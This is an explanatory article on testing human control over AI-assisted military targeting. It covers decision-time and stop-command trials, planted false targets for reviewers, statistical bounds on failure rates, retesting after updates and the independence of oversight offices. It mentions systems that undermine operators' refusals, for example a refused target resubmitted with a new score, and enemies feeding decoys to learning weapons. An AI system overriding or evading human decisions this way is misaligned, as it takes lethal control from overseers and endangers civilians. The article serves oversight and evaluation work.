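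After a strike kills a family, investigators can test whether another operator would have stopped it. They can give ten other trained operators the same picture, the same rules and the same 20 seconds to decide. They should mix the case in with ordinary ones so that nobody guesses which it is, and withhold how the strike ended, which reduces hindsight bias. If eight of the ten also approve the strike, a different operator would probably not have saved the family, and the inquiry should turn to the people who designed the job. If eight refuse, the original operator bears more responsibility.

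### Turning control into requirements

A NATO research group has tried to make human control something engineers can test. GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems* dates the release of its report to 14 January 2026. The group's requirements, as Boardman and McNeish present them, follow six dimensions of control that an earlier NATO team had identified. A person can have more or less of each. The draft requirements leave the thresholds blank, so a system must provide "sufficient time", for example, and each project has to decide how much that is. For the hunt for a rocket launcher, a project might fill in the blanks like this (the thresholds are invented):

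| Dimension | Possible requirement |
| --- | --- |
| Freedom of choice | The operator can approve, refuse, wait or ask for another view, and needs no permission to refuse |
| Ability to affect the system | An abort turns the weapon away within 2 seconds in at least 99 percent of attempts |
| Time to decide | At least 60 seconds pass between the request and the last moment when a refusal would work |
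| Understanding of the situation | The operator can name every building within 200 metres and give the age of the picture |
| Understanding of the system | The operator knows which mode the drone is in and why it proposed this target |
| Ability to predict behaviour | The operator correctly predicts the drone's response to nine out of ten test events |

Someone independent of the supplier should set the test thresholds before testing begins. Otherwise, a supplier whose drone allows five seconds for a decision could set the minimum at five seconds and pass.

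A force also has to test the whole group of people and machines together. Boardman and McNeish warn that people can control each system separately but lose control once the systems are connected. For example, three reviewers might each assume that another has checked for civilians. *Team Metrics (2024)*, a paper for the same NATO symposium at which Boardman and McNeish presented their work, calls for measures of coordination and readiness across such a group. In its summary of the symposium, NATO's Science and Technology Organisation (STO) asked for "robust evaluation metrics", which suggests that nobody had a settled set of measures.

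### Six checks

An evaluator can start by comparing the time an operator had with the time the operator used. An attack that fails the decision-time test was never under the operator's control. If the operator had plenty of time but answered in four seconds, the evaluator has to find out why. A quick answer may be sound if the target was a bridge that analysts had already studied for a week. A more telling sign is whether the operator takes longer over harder decisions. An operator who spends six seconds on both a radar in the desert and a launcher beside a clinic probably isn't weighing the risk to the clinic.

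The next step is to test what the operator knew when approving. In a simulator, the evaluator can freeze the exercise just after an approval, blank the screen and ask what was near the launcher, how old the picture was and what the drone would do if the link failed. An operator who can't answer didn't use that information, even if it was on the screen. Nobody can freeze a real mission, but software can record which images the operator opened before approving.

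The third check is how often operators refuse and whether they are right. The evaluator needs a separate source, such as later photographs or a site visit, to establish what the target was. The evaluator should also track what happens to refused proposals. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, argue that a system undermines human control if its design stops people's decisions from taking effect. Their example is a diagnostic tool, which must let a doctor change its conclusion and then act on the change. In a targeting system, a refused launcher might reappear ten minutes later with a slightly different score, and the next reviewer, unaware of the refusal, might approve it.

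Testers should check the stop command by ordering aborts during real flights against practice targets, because pressing the button while the drone is parked tests very little. The aborts should come when the crew doesn't expect them, including in the last few seconds before a strike and during jamming. Testers should measure the time from the order until the weapon turns away. The system fails the test if the operator can't find the control, the command doesn't arrive or the weapon doesn't respond.

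Testers should then cut the link before an approval, just after one, and after the weapon's release. They need to leave it off until any waiting period runs out, and can check that old approvals have expired when they restore it. The crew should write down beforehand what they expect the drone to do, since a drone that behaves as its engineers intended can still surprise its operator.

The last check is on the logs. An investigator who wasn't present gets the records of a test attack and tries to work out who set the limits, what the operator could see, which alternatives the software offered and which version of it was running. The testers staged the attack, so they can check the investigator's answers. A log that records only button presses will fail, because it shows that someone approved the attack but not what they approved. A weapon that can't transmit its records needs a recorder that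 survives the explosion.

### Planting false targets

The most direct test of a reviewer is to put known errors among the proposals. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. The choice of error determines what the test measures:

- A farm truck with pipes on its roof tests whether the reviewer looks closely at the picture.
- A former barracks that is now a school tests whether the reviewer consults a second source.
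- A real launcher that a bus approaches after the approval tests whether the operator keeps watching.
- A real launcher that testers have hidden from the software's list tests whether anyone looks beyond the list.

Without known errors, a refusal rate is almost meaningless. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that three reviewers each see 1,000 proposals, of which 100 are planted errors:

| Reviewer | Errors refused | Correct proposals refused | All refusals |
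| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 80 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 12.5 percent |
| B | 30 of 100 | 270 of 900 | 30 percent |
| C | 5 of 100 | 9 of 900 | 1.4 percent |

Reviewer B refuses the most proposals but adds nothing, because B refuses 30 percent of both the errors and the correct proposals, as someone refusing at random could. Reviewer C approves nearly everything. C's 95 missed errors prove carelessness, but the low refusal rate alone would not, because a careful reviewer whose software was right 99 percent of the time would also refuse only about 1 percent of proposals.

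Reviewers look harder when they know that errors have been planted, and probably also when one proposal in ten is wrong rather than one in a hundred. A realistic test therefore has to be unannounced and include few errors, which makes it slow. At one planted error per 100 proposals, a unit has to review 30,000 proposals to encounter 300 planted errors.

Planting errors in a live queue is also dangerous, because a reviewer may approve one. The software would then have to block the attack automatically, and testers would have to prove that the block works before relying on it. Replaying recorded missions on a training network is safer, but the reviewers know that nobody will die if they are wrong.

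### How many trials are enough

Suppose the stop command works in all 300 test flights. The true failure rate could still be above zero, and testers can calculate how far above. If each attempt fails with probability p, the chance of 300 successes in a row is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 300 times. Testers look for the p at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

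If the true failure rate were above about 1 percent, 300 trials without a failure would happen less than one time in twenty, so about 1 percent is the 95 percent upper bound on the rate. Dividing three by the number of trials gives a quick estimate of this bound.

| Trials without a failure | 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate |
| --- | --- |
| 30 | About 10 percent |
| 300 | About 1 percent |
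| 3,000 | About 0.1 percent |

Even if the command works in all 30 trials, it might still fail in nearly 100 of every 1,000 emergencies. A single failure makes the test much longer, because testers then need about 470 trials in total to bring the upper bound on the failure rate back to 1 percent. The same arithmetic applies to reviewers. A reviewer who catches 27 of 30 planted errors seems to miss 10 percent, but the upper bound on their miss rate is about 24 percent.

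All of this assumes independent trials under the conditions of real use. If testers film 30 scenes and show each one to the software ten times, and it always gives the same answer for the same scene, they have 300 results but only 30 independent trials, so the bound is 10 percent. If they fly only in clear weather, 300 successes don't show how the system performs in fog. Operators at a test range are also rested and not under fire, so they may perform differently in combat.

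The calculation treats failures as random, but an enemy can cause them on purpose. An enemy who finds that a certain camouflage net fools the software will put that net on every vehicle. A failure that testers saw once in 1,000 trials, or never, can then happen every day.

*Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) explains why thousands of combat missions may not solve the shortage of trials. It warns that a force may judge the effects of its attacks with the same data systems that informed the decision to attack. Software that mistook a truck for a launcher may then report a destroyed launcher, and the mistake is counted as a success. The article calls the result an "illusion of precision and control". Combat records can count as trials only if someone checks a sample of the targets by other means.

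### The model in "Losing the Loop"

Annett and Giordano want control to take a different form as a system becomes more autonomous. The second part of *Losing the Loop* sets out five levels, which differ from Sharkey's:

| Level | What the AI does | Main risk | What people must do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Assistive | Gathers data and makes recommendations | Too much confidence in the output | Check and interpret it |
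| 2. Advisory | Ranks options and shapes plans | Fewer options, and bias from the start | Question its assumptions and logic |
| 3. Supervisory | Carries out limited tasks | Passive monitoring | Intervene at planned points and hold compulsory reviews |
| 4. Conditional | Selects and acts within set missions | Responsibility spread among many people | Build ethical limits and accountability into the system |
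| 5. High autonomy | Adapts and directs itself in complex surroundings | Unclear command, and escalation | Validate it before deployment and limit its use through doctrine |

Their model for managing these levels is Synthesized Command and Control, which they also presented in Breaking Defense. Here they name three mechanisms: required stops for human approval when a situation escalates past a set threshold, outputs that people can understand, and decision logs that others can audit. Commanders would lower the autonomy when the risk is high and could raise it, with safeguards, when time is short.

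Evaluators can easily test the compulsory stops by staging an escalation, such as a second launcher appearing near a clinic, and checking whether the system waits for a person. But Annett and Giordano give no thresholds, report no trial, and don't explain what a commander should do when the risk is high and time is short.

Annett and Giordano's definition of meaningful involvement also has a gap, because a weapon that nobody watches could meet it. The definition requires people to be able to understand, challenge or override the system's output either when the decision is made or through "upstream design authority", so it could be enough that engineers once had authority over the design. Annett and Giordano recognize the danger when they write that level 5 removes human judgment from the point of action, but an evaluator couldn't use their definition to fail such a weapon. The first part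 of the article also overstates current policy by claiming that Directive 3000.09 mandates human involvement in every engagement.

### After an update

A test result applies to one version of the software, used by people with certain training in certain conditions. Boardman and McNeish want a force to reassess a system after engineers retrain its model, when it moves to a new environment and when it joins a larger network. The reason for the change can guide the choice of tests:

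| Change | What to test again before use |
| --- | --- |
| New recognition model | Planted errors, including every case that an earlier version got wrong |
| New display | Decision time, the operator's knowledge and refusals, with the actual operators |
| New radio or link software | Stop commands and behaviour without a link |
| New region, season or enemy | Recognition of local objects, and the operators' predictions |
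| New crew | Everything that depends on the operator |

Testers can't assume that a small change has small effects. If engineers retrain a model to recognise a new camouflage pattern, it may get worse at telling trucks from launchers. This also complicates the rule that field teams may narrow a weapon's targets without waiting for approval, because retraining a model can widen the targets by accident, whereas deleting a target type from a list can only narrow them.

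Some systems keep learning in the field without an engineer's involvement. Ayeza Areej, a researcher in Islamabad, argues in Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* that certification loses its meaning as such a system adapts, because it covers specified conditions at one point in time. An enemy could also use decoys and camouflage to feed the system misleading data. Areej acknowledges that the recent drone attacks in Ukraine did not involve this kind of learning. The simplest safeguard would be to let the weapon collect data in the field but keep its behaviour fixed until engineers have tested a new version.

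Investigators also need to know which version of the software was running. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction, in force since 8 September 2026, for teams that write software with AI. People must review and approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function, and teams must record which models, versions and important datasets they used. These rules help people trace a faulty change, but reviewers can't tell from the code how an operator will respond to the new version.

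Monitoring after deployment is patchy. Auditors at GAO surveyed officials from ten Pentagon AI projects, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project once it was deployed, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten responses can't represent all 378 AI uses the Pentagon had reported by February, a total given in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. Still, officials who don't know whether anyone will monitor their project are unlikely to notice when human control weakens.

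Someone must also be able to withdraw approval. Three senior officials have to approve a weapon under the American directive, but a battery commander who sees it malfunction can't wait for them. A workable arrangement would let any commander suspend the weapon locally and let an independent test office suspend a software version everywhere, while only the original approvers could restore it. The conditions for suspension should be set in advance. For example, a version might lose its approval if reviewers catch fewer than 70 percent of planted errors in a month. A rule suspending Patriot's automatic mode after any attack on a friendly aircraft, except against a confirmed missile raid, might have prevented the second shootdown in 2003.

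The office that tests a weapon needs to be independent of the people who want it in service. GAO reports that the Pentagon's chief AI office both leads the development and deployment of AI and oversees its responsible use. An office that has to speed up adoption has a reason not to suspend the systems it helped deliver. In August 2025 the Pentagon moved the chief AI office, which had reported directly to the deputy secretary, under its research and engineering chief.

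### Faster approval or fuller testing

"The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," Hegseth said when he announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. His point has merit, because soldiers who wait for a new weapon still have to fight, perhaps with less accurate artillery or no defence against drones. The results of long tests can also go out of date. If the enemy changes its camouflage in the third month of a six-month trial, the results apply to vehicles that no longer look the same.

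The argument for shorter testing is weaker when a failure is rare, deadly and easy for an enemy to provoke, because a short test is likely to miss it. A bad failure can also cause a longer delay than the test would have, as the restrictions on Patriot showed. In June, Gallego asked Hegseth for details of the safeguards for any revision that "compresses" testing. He also asked whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm during development and testing. Owen Daniels, a Georgetown University analyst, told Military Times that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI", since operators also learn from testing what a system can and can't do.

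When a force cuts its testing, it probably cuts the tests of human reviewers first. Software can classify a million recorded images overnight, but testing reviewers takes realistic cases and weeks of trained people's time. The NATO symposium's summary expresses concern about human factors becoming "the first victim of speed (again)". Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026) reports that the project's office will try out a buying process that emphasises rapid testing and fielding. That process could include quick tests of operators, but the schedule would have to reserve time for them.

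Better facilities would ease the conflict. The June memorandum that ordered the directive's update also called for an AI test range and standard testing methods, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*. Engineers might be able to test a new version in days instead of months if they could use a range that already had trained crews, jammers and a library of planted errors.

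Until then, approval in stages seems the best compromise. After 30 trials without a failure, a force could use a weapon where a failure would waste a missile but is unlikely to kill a bystander, such as over empty sea under supervision. It could allow use near civilians only after hundreds of varied trials, including some with planted errors to test whether reviewers catch them. Even when a request is urgent, the force shouldn't skip the checks on stop commands, lost links and logs, which take little time compared with the rest. The early approval should also expire on a fixed date unless the remaining trials have taken place, because a unit that has come to depend on a weapon will resist giving it back.
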